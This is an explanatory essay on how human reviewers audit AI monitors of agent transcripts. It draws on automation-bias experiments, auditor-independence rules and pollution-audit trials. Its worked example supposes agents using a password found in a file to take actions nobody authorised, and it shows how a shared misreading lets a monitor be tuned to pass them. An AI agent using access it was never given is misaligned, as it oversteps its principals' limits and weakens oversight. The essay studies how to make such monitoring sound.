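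Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts break a company's rule against unauthorised actions. In 50 of them, the agent used a password it had found in a file. The reviewers take "unauthorised" to mean "explicitly forbidden", and nobody had forbidden this, so they pass all 50. They make no other mistakes, work blind and agree with each other perfectly. At first, the monitor flags 120 of the other 150 bad transcripts, 30 of the 50 password cases and 50 acceptable transcripts. The team treats the 30 flagged password cases as false alarms and tunes the monitor until it stops flagging them.

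| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, by the team's key | 80% | 80% |
| Precision, by the team's key | 60% | 71% |
| True sensitivity | 75% | 60% |
| True precision | 75% | 71% |

The monitor has become worse on both counts, even though it has improved by the team's own measure. Using new transcripts for the audit would not help, nor would new reviewers who learned the rule from the same guidelines and colleagues. Statistical corrections would not help either, because they cannot remove systematic errors in the human labels they rely on (*Beyond Hard Labels*, 2026).

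Search researchers have measured a similar effect with an AI evaluator in place of the team. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) reordered search systems' results using Umbrela, an AI model that rates how relevant a document is. Human assessors found the reordered results better. But 12 systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 when Umbrela's own ratings served as the answer key, and between 0.68 and 0.72 when human ratings did.

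People with the same training can interpret a rule very differently. When Lepetit-Aimon's specialists disagreed about whether a small red spot was a haemorrhage or a bulge in a blood vessel, one chose haemorrhage 76% of the time and another 6%. Two of the three still disagreed after reviewing disputed cases together. A program tuned to the first specialist's markings would do well in that specialist's blind audit and badly in the other's. In *Safety-constrained and runtime-assured LLM multi-agent decision making for intelligent vehicle systems*, two experts from different fields labelled 150 driving scenarios without seeing the AI's draft and differed on at least one point in 64 of them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares AI judges with separate groups of annotators for this reason, and reports large disagreements between the groups on individual items.

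Whether a shared reading is an error depends on who has authority to interpret the rule. If the company has left the meaning of "unauthorised" to its review team, the team's labels are correct by definition, and its audit properly measures whether the monitor follows company policy. But if the rule exists to stop agents from using access that nobody gave them, the 50 password cases are failures however the team labels them. The team's labels can't show which is right, because every reviewer would label the cases the same way.

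## Experiments on people who oversee an AI's decisions

If a rule allows two readings, researchers can't be certain which labels are mistakes. Most experiments on human oversight avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. People see an AI's advice, which may be right or wrong, and the researchers measure whether they decide correctly.

### Following a wrong flag and missing an unflagged problem

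Automation bias leads to two kinds of error: commission errors, in which people accept wrong advice, as when a reviewer upholds a false alarm, and omission errors, in which they miss something the machine did not flag.

Commission errors cause most of the harm in adjudication. Reviewers working through a queue never see what the monitor failed to flag, so if they trust it too much, they will mainly stop agents or undo work without good reason. They can still make an omission error within a flagged transcript, for example if the monitor quotes one suspicious command and they overlook a worse one further down.

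Omission errors matter much more in an audit, where reviewers have to find what the monitor missed. In the 10,000-transcript example, suppose reviewers check every transcript with the monitor's verdict on the screen and make only the mistakes in the table.

| | No automation bias | Accept half of the false alarms | Overlook half of the monitor's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' mistakes | 0 | 147 | 30 |
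| Monitor's measured sensitivity | 70% | 83% | 82% |
| Monitor's measured precision | 32% | 66% | 32% |

Thirty omission errors raise the monitor's measured sensitivity about as much as 147 commission errors do. The omission errors are also harder to find, because they are among more than 9,500 transcripts that both the monitor and the reviewers passed.

Researchers can test for commission errors by giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. Most of the experiments below do this, so they provide more evidence about adjudication than about auditing.

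### How far advice moves a judgement

Advice can also shift a judgement without reversing it. Researchers measure the shift with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. An AI's estimate is 40%, and the pathologist then revises their estimate to 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A negative weight means they moved away from it. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined.

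Giving advice a weight of about 0.5 is sensible if the adviser is as accurate as you are and makes unrelated mistakes. But the formula also implies that

final judgement − advice = (1 − weight) × (first judgement − advice)

so a weight of 0.5 halves the gap between the person and the AI. A reviewer who uses a monitor's score in this way may well make better decisions. An auditor who compared the reviewer's final scores with the monitor's would see only half of their real disagreement.

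In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images on their own, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI, a working system, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues counted an expert's estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires.

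In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold. In another 29, the AI's advice led an expert to correct a mistake. More of these changes were therefore harmful than helpful, although the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the AI's help. Because the 7% is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right, the experts must have followed wrong advice more than 7% of the time when they received it.

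The average was 0.51 on a version of the weight that always falls between 0 and 1. Rosbach and colleagues compare this with earlier research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice. But their version ignores the direction of a change. A pathologist who moved from 20% to 10% after seeing the AI's 40% would have an ordinary weight of −0.5 but would score 0.25 on this version, as if they had partly accepted the advice.

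No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the apparent influence of the advice may be ordinary inconsistency. Experts change some of their judgements even without advice, as the fingerprint examiners did, and a second look may bring them closer to the truth and therefore closer to an accurate AI's answers.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The experts followed the AI into an error equally often with and without it, 19 times in 280. But these wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, and the average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. Nineteen errors are too few to put much trust in the comparison of error rates. Reviewers' time pressure also usually comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown on each one.

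More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts relied on it more when they felt confident in their assisted judgement, and they were more confident on average with the AI than without it. A team therefore can't assume reviewers will feel unsure about cases where a monitor has misled them.

### When checking makes people more confident in a mistake

Overseers usually know that the AI they are checking is right most of the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that their AI was usually right and tested whether they could still find its mistakes.

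In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer, discussed the question with the language model GPT-3.5, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for exactly three of the four. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after the conversation, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by always copying the model's direct answers.

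Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better, but they moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned to test accuracy in those cases separately, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, arguments for both sides would be more useful in an audit than the overall accuracy suggests, because an audit is meant to find the monitor's mistakes.

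In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself or combined what they had learned by questioning it in different ways. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or competent at deception.

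The second study gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 similar questions. For each, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%.

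Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. For example, an answer about contract law might state a rule correctly but apply it to the wrong party. Someone who looks up the rule and finds that the AI described it accurately will trust the conclusion more, although the mistake is in the step they didn't check.

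Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. The group was small, but the result suggests that overseers gained little from seeing GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Choosing the right auditors may therefore matter at least as much as deciding what to show them.

An experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022 had been more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the experiment's data, they found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the success may have come from people using their own answer when they knew it and the model's when they didn't. That strategy works only when people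 know things the model doesn't, which is less common now because current models know far more than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's verdict

People may do better if they commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a procedure based on RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see the system's rating and confirm or change it. They disagree with it only about 3% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement could reflect over-trust, but officials would also have good reason to agree if most ratings are correct ratings of low risk.

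In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain judged three criminal cases. In each case, all the witness statements pointed to the same verdict. A fictitious AI gave the right verdict in two cases and the wrong one in the last. One group saw the AI's verdict, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first. The table shows how many people's own judgements were right.

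| | Judged before seeing the AI's verdict | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the case where the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Right in both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |

When the AI's verdict was right, it helped people about as much as it misled them when it was wrong. A team that only wants good decisions might therefore show reviewers an accurate monitor's verdict before they judge. For an audit, reviewers still need to judge before seeing the verdict, however accurate the monitor is.

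Judging first did much less for the final decision. In the case where the AI's verdict was wrong, 66% of the group that judged first were right before seeing the verdict, and 43% were right after. In the other group, 34% were right when they confirmed or changed the same verdict. The difference between 43% and 34% could easily be due to chance. The evidence on final decisions is mixed, because an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, found the highest accuracy when people judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate.

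Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong verdict outright. Another 67 rated the probability of the defendant's guilt as "medium", although the statements clearly indicated either guilt or innocence. Counting only outright acceptance would have missed most of the AI's influence. In the second experiment, 260 people rated the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements indicated innocence but the AI's verdict was guilty, people who judged before seeing the verdict gave an average rating of 18, and people who had already seen it gave an average of 28.

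Reviewers who have long worked with a monitor can probably guess its verdict, so hiding the verdict may not be enough. Recchia and colleagues warn that overseers who know roughly what a model would claim may lean towards that claim before they start.

### Soldiers, civilians and an aircraft recognition task

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. The cadets gave a first answer, then received a recommendation they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether answering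 first helped.

In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjustment for differences between the groups.

The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public identified 52%, when guessing would give 50%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the public had taken part three years earlier, and the cadets may have differed in other ways.

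Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Only about half of the trials came with correct advice, so 45% of all trials would be about 90% of the trials with correct advice. The figure probably exaggerates the problem, because in many of those trials the person's first answer was presumably already right and there was nothing to change.

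Rejecting correct advice can be as serious as following wrong advice. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, compared with 4.6% otherwise. Hearing this made no such difference to the public. Telling trained reviewers how accurate the monitor is might therefore help them, but a figure from a circular audit would lead them to trust it too much. Accurate figures may also have a drawback. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied, so reviewers may become less able to catch a monitor's remaining mistakes as it improves.

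### Experts who discount AI and teachers who defer to it

Some experts working on familiar tasks make the opposite mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but extra contextual information did.

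The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information. Suppose a radiologist and an AI both base their conclusions on the same shadow on an X-ray. Their agreement adds little, but a radiologist who counts it as independent evidence will become too confident. A reviewer could make the same mistake when a monitor reaches the same conclusion from the same transcript.

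People's opinions of an AI also do not reliably predict how much they will depend on it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although the label did not change their accuracy or their reliance on the advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* reports that even studies with similar designs, in which an AI suggests one answer and an expert accepts or rejects it, have produced conflicting results on whether experts show automation bias. Rosbach's experiment gave mixed evidence of this bias. The pathologists followed the AI across the threshold in only 67 of 560 judgements, but more than half of those changes were wrong.

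Expertise gave less protection in a much larger experiment on marking schoolwork. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list next to it showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the suggested mark came from a human colleague or from an AI.

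| Average distance from the fair mark | Mark attributed to a colleague | Mark attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Suggested mark too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The difference was 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. The AI label made no significant difference for the lenient mark. Younger teachers and those more confident with technology seemed to defer more to the harsh AI mark, although these differences were uncertain.

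A monitor's false alarm resembles the harsh mark, because both indicate a fault where there is little or none. If reviewers react as the teachers did, they will uphold more false alarms from an AI than from a colleague. But the AI label accounts for only a small part of the teachers' errors. Even when the suggestion came from a colleague and teachers had the right answers in front of them, their marks were on average more than a point away from the fair mark. If a person wrote the flags instead of an AI, most of the anchoring would probably remain.

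The experiment also made the fair mark unusually easy to find, whereas reviewers of AI transcripts rarely have a list of correct answers. Goulas and colleagues point out that in realistic conditions, ambiguity and fatigue could make people rely on the AI either more or less.

### Training, accountability and pay

AI mistakes can still mislead people who have been trained in how AI works. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course diagnosed fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for a randomly chosen group. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, the trial had 44 doctors and six cases, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and those who received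 the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly less well.

Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm. The West Point experiment compares people with and without military training, but nobody assigned the training at random. A convincing test would train a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and then give all of them the same wrong flags.

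A team could also train reviewers in the task itself, as distinct from teaching them about AI. The teachers who were most confident with technology seemed to defer more to harsh AI marks. The cadets followed wrong advice less than the public did, and although they knew more about AI, they were also much better at recognising aircraft. These results fit the idea that skill at the task protects people more than familiarity with AI does, but neither experiment tested it.

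None of these studies randomly varied accountability, for example by telling some overseers that they would have to justify their decisions. The closest evidence comes from Goulas and colleagues, who questioned teachers after the marking. Their analysis suggests that teachers left harsh marks uncorrected partly because they saw the AI as responsible for its own grade. A team could try to prevent this by making clear that the reviewer is responsible for the final decision. But some teachers may have been justifying their marks in hindsight, and none of these studies shows that changing who is responsible would change the marks.

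The evidence on pay is slightly better, but it is not encouraging. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, telling a random half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect on accuracy. However, participants could earn the bonus only if an AI became much more accurate by imitating their questioning, and none earned it. In the second study, later participants received $15 for every correct answer, and they still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing research. The effect of this payment is unclear because the researchers did not assign it at random and changed the instructions at the same time. Together with the bonus that did not help people checking emissions figures, these results suggest that overseers miss errors for reasons other than lack of effort.

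### Auditing a monitor tuned on one's own rulings

None of these studies asked people to audit a system tuned on their own decisions. Participants dealt with an AI that other people had built, and they had no earlier rulings to defend.

Some related findings suggest that people would be less critical of a monitor tuned on their own rulings. *Annie, Are You Okay?* notes that people trust advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. Agudo and colleagues also describe another experiment by Green and Chen, in which people followed an algorithm more when it rated Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* describes a "customisation bias", in which people over-trust an AI because they mistakenly believe that its output reflects their own knowledge or input. That belief would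 be partly true of a monitor tuned on a reviewer's rulings, which could make the bias stronger.

But reviewers might be good at auditing such a monitor, because they would know which of their rulings had been difficult. They might also have changed their minds since making those rulings. We can't tell from the related findings how much any of this matters, but an experiment could measure it.

Researchers could tune two monitors, each on the rulings of a different group of reviewers. Both groups would then audit both monitors on new cases with known answers. At first, nobody would know which monitor was which. If reviewers still overlooked more mistakes by the monitor tuned on their own rulings, they and the monitor would probably be misjudging the same cases. The researchers could then repeat the audit with new cases, telling a random half of the reviewers which monitor had been tuned on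 their rulings. If those reviewers became more lenient towards it than the other half did, they would be protecting their own work. Using auditors who had not made the original rulings would remove that leniency, but not a misreading of the rules that the whole team shared.

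## Independence rules in auditing, and trials of whether they work

Several professions adopted independence rules without waiting for an experiment like this. They assume that even honest people are poor judges of work they are responsible for, so their rules bar most of those people from auditing it.

### What accountants may not audit

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an ethics code that many countries use as the basis for their own. The code defines a self-review threat as the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement, made by themselves or anyone else at their firm, that their present work relies on.

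The staff comparison in IESBA's *Non-Assurance Services* (2021) shows that the older code prohibited audit firms from selling particular services to clients. IESBA's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021) added a general ban. APESB (2021), which sets ethical standards for Australian accountants, summarises it as a ban on any non-audit service that creates a self-review threat at a "public interest entity", such as a listed company or a bank.

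An audit firm must turn down either the service or the audit if the results of the service might affect the client's accounts or financial controls and the audit team might then evaluate or rely on the firm's own work. According to a summary by IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator, the amount of money at stake does not affect whether this self-review threat exists, and the bans also apply to technology that a firm sells or licenses to the client.

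The rules still allow a firm to give advice on matters that come up during the audit, provided it does not take over management's decisions. They also allow it to do routine bookkeeping for clients that are not public interest entities, with safeguards such as using staff from outside the audit team.

A reviewer whose rulings were used to tune a monitor would fail this test, because the audit would evaluate a product of the reviewer's earlier judgements. The reviewer's colleagues would also fail, since the threat extends to the whole firm. Both would fail even if only a few of the rulings had been wrong.

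But an accountant checks a firm's books against published standards that the firm did not write. A review team may have no such outside standard. If the company has left the team to decide what "unauthorised" means, outsiders brought in to replace the reviewers would have to learn the rule from the same people they were meant to be independent of.

### The American bans, rotation and cooling-off

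The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work. The Act forbids a firm that audits a public company from also keeping its books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets or running its internal audit. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, a firm may still provide some of these services if it is reasonable to conclude that it will not have to audit the results. Other services, including tax advice, need advance approval from the client's audit committee.

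The ban on designing financial systems is the closest match for a monitor. A reviewer who rewrote the monitor's prompt or chose its threshold helped design the system that the audit will test. A reviewer who only decided cases, and whose rulings someone else later used to tune the monitor, is more like a bookkeeper. The Act would bar both from the audit, although the second may not know that their rulings were used this way.

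Sarbanes-Oxley also limits how long the same people can audit a company. The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must both step down after five consecutive years, and under the Commission's rules they cannot return for another five. A firm with fewer than five public clients and fewer than ten partners is exempt if the regulator inspects each of those audits at least once every three years.

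A separate cooling-off rule covers auditors who change jobs. If a company hires a chief executive or finance chief who worked on its audit in the past year, the audit firm has to give up the client. This rule guards against auditors going easy on a former colleague. A reviewer who becomes an auditor moves in the opposite direction, which IESBA's code also covers by barring people who had significant influence over a client's accounts from the team auditing the period in which they had it.

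IESBA's rule, applied to monitors, would stop reviewers from auditing any version tuned on their rulings. They could audit a later version only if the team rebuilt it from other people's rulings. A five-year rotation would do little, because a company may replace its monitor several times in that period.

### Waiting periods for internal auditors

Internal auditors work for the organisation they audit, so they are a better comparison for a company's own reviewers. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, auditors must not assess specific activities for which they were previously responsible. Auditors are presumed to lack objectivity about an activity if they were responsible for it within the past 12 months.

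The usual remedy for a possible conflict of interest is to assign someone else to the audit. If the head of internal audit is also responsible for the activity being audited, someone outside the internal audit department has to oversee the work. However, the standards allow internal auditors to give advice on an activity they used to run if they first disclose the possible conflict to whoever asked for it.

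Under this rule, a reviewer could probably audit the monitor after a year away from the review queue. But the monitor might still rely on rulings the reviewer made two years ago, in which case the reviewer would still be auditing their own work. The FBI's retests of fingerprint examiners showed that time away does not reliably correct a person's mistakes. A reviewer who has been away for a year may also know little about how the company's current agents behave.

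The exception for advice is more useful. Reviewers could explain which rulings were difficult and which kinds of failure they suspect the monitor misses, while someone else chooses the cases and writes the report.

### Independent validation of bank models

Banks use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise US banks, issued SR 11-7, a guidance document on such models. Validators were to have no role in developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. The guidance applied whenever a bank relied on a model for decisions, with more scrutiny for models that mattered more.

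The regulators considered separate reporting lines insufficient without "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the knowledge to find a model's flaws, a reason to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. They let developers and users do some of the validation, because these people often understood the model best, but required an independent party to review their work critically and do further checks.

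A reviewer who works from a monitor's flags every day is one of its users, so under SR 11-7 the reviewer could not validate the monitor alone. The reviewer could label test cases if an independent person selected them, rechecked a sample and calculated the results. The accountants' code has no equivalent arrangement for public interest entities.

Banks also have an advantage over monitoring teams because they eventually find out which borrowers failed to repay. A monitoring team may never have any evidence of whether an agent's conduct was acceptable beyond its reviewers' decisions. But a bank's repayment records cover only people who received loans, so the bank can't see how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Similarly, a team can't see from its review queue which transcripts the monitor wrongly let through.

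### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

These rules work only if independence changes what auditors report. The best test comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. The auditor sent the results to the state regulator, which could punish factories that broke the limits.

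Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the others with the old one. The new system made three changes from the start:

- **Random assignment.** Factories no longer chose their auditors, so an auditor could not win business by being lenient.
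- **Central pay.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so a factory could not withhold it after a bad report.
- **Back-checks.** A separate technical team measured some of the same pollution sources again, usually soon after the auditor's visit.

In the second year, auditors in the new system also earned more if their readings were closer to those from the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory met a limit. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the worst polluters making most of the cuts.

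The old system's auditors were outsiders with no earlier rulings to defend, but that did not make them independent. The trial can't show which of the three changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them at once. The fixed fee was also higher than many factories had been paying, so some of the gain may have come from auditors being able to afford proper measurements.

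An AI company could copy each of the changes by drawing auditors at random from a pool instead of letting the monitor's developers choose them, paying them from a budget that the developers don't control, and having someone else relabel some of the cases. Back-checks would be particularly good at exposing reviewers who copy the monitor. In the 10,000-transcript example, a perfect expert who rechecked 100 random flagged transcripts would expect to find about 7 mistakes if the reviewers were blind and about 37 if they copied the monitor half the time. Rechecking 100 unflagged transcripts would barely help to detect copying, because the expert would expect to find about one mistake either way.

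No company has a perfect expert, though, and it is easier to remeasure a factory chimney's emissions than to reassess an agent's conduct. The Gujarat auditors also probably knew that many of their readings were false, so to improve they only had to report what they could already measure. Reviewers who sincerely misread a rule would not improve just because someone else paid them.

### Auditors who believe their own biased judgements

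*Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), by Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, describes experiments on whether a conflict of interest changes what people believe or only what they report. Participants valued a fictional company. Some took the side of the seller, who wanted a high price, and others took the side of the buyer. Their valuations favoured their own side, even when they gave private estimates and could earn money for accuracy, so they seem to have believed their biased figures.

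Professional auditors showed a similar bias in an experiment that Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore describe in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). The 139 auditors read five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company whose accounts they were reading had hired them, and the other half imagined working for a company that did business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to conclude that the accounts followed the rules.

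The participants in this experiment had no real clients to lose. The bias might be stronger when real money is at stake, or weaker when colleagues and regulators check the work. A 2002 experiment by Ronald King supports the second possibility. Participants who played auditors and belonged to a group with its own norms resisted the self-serving bias.

These experiments tested loyalty to a client rather than to one's own earlier decisions. F. David Schoorman's 1988 field study of performance reviews comes closer to self-review. Supervisors who had helped hire an employee and agreed with the decision later rated that employee more favourably than supervisors who had played no part, while those who had opposed the hire gave lower ratings. Schoorman could not randomly assign who made the hiring decisions, but his results suggest that a reviewer might favour a monitor tuned on their own rulings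 and be harsh on one tuned on rulings they had disputed.

Disclosing a conflict of interest may not correct the bias it causes. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help people estimate how much money was in a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Similarly, an audit report could warn readers that the monitor had been tuned on the reviewers' own rulings, but readers could not tell how much to adjust the score.

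### Mixed results from bans and rotation

The evidence from financial audits is less clear than that from the Gujarat trial. In a paper subtitled *Was the U.S. Government Right?*, William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) examined companies that had to correct their published accounts. These companies had not consistently paid their auditors more than other companies did for designing financial systems or doing internal audits, two of the services Congress had banned. They had paid more for unspecified services and less for tax advice.

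A correction appears in the records only after someone finds the mistake. If self-review made auditors overlook errors, some of those errors would never have been corrected, so this evidence could underestimate the harm. Companies that bought system design services from their auditors may also have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

Rotation has a clearer drawback, because a new auditor has to learn how the client works. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent accounts in the United States were more common in an auditor's first three years with a company, and found no increase after many years. Some companies may have changed auditor because they were already in trouble, but the result doesn't support the idea that long relationships are the main danger.

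Italy has required companies to change audit firms for decades. Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues (2015) found that new firms there spent about 17% more hours than normal on the first audit, while charging about 16% less. Earnings quality was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. When the US Government Accountability Office asked large audit firms in 2003 about a similar rule, nearly all expected first-year costs to rise by more than 20%. The firms had an interest in keeping their clients, but the additional hours in Italy suggest that the extra work was real.

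Changing the audit partner but keeping the firm may preserve more knowledge than changing firms. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) studied compulsory partner rotation in China, where they could see how often auditors made companies correct their accounts before publication. These corrections were more common in the new partner's first year and in the old partner's last year, perhaps because the departing partner knew someone else would soon look at the work.

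American law requires companies to change audit partners but not audit firms. The European Union also requires most listed companies, banks and insurers to change firms after ten years, although countries may allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. Neither approach is clearly better on this evidence. For auditing an AI monitor, the Chinese result suggests rotating the person who leads the audit and passing on detailed notes. Reviewers might then check more carefully because a successor will see their work, and the notes would preserve some of what they had learned.

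### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act directly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but has few provisions on independence. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

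The Act does not require a company to show that its overseers catch the system's mistakes. Awareness may not be enough for them to do so, since flawed suggestions misled even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial. Article 14 also does not bar the same overseers from supplying the labels used to test the system.

For systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces, the Act also requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Mayfield case showed why the confirmations should be separate. Lawmakers may exempt police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

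Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Many monitors would not be covered even then. For example, checking a coding agent's transcripts is not one of the high-risk uses the Act lists.

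### Terms for evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators of AI companies work mainly under contracts and voluntary promises. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving METR staff "employee-like access". Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026).

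Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on funding from individuals, charities and government bodies.

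OpenAI's terms vary by evaluator. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts |
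| Money | No payment from Anthropic | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and equipment |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in set categories | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce plans to publish which requests OpenAI refused. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

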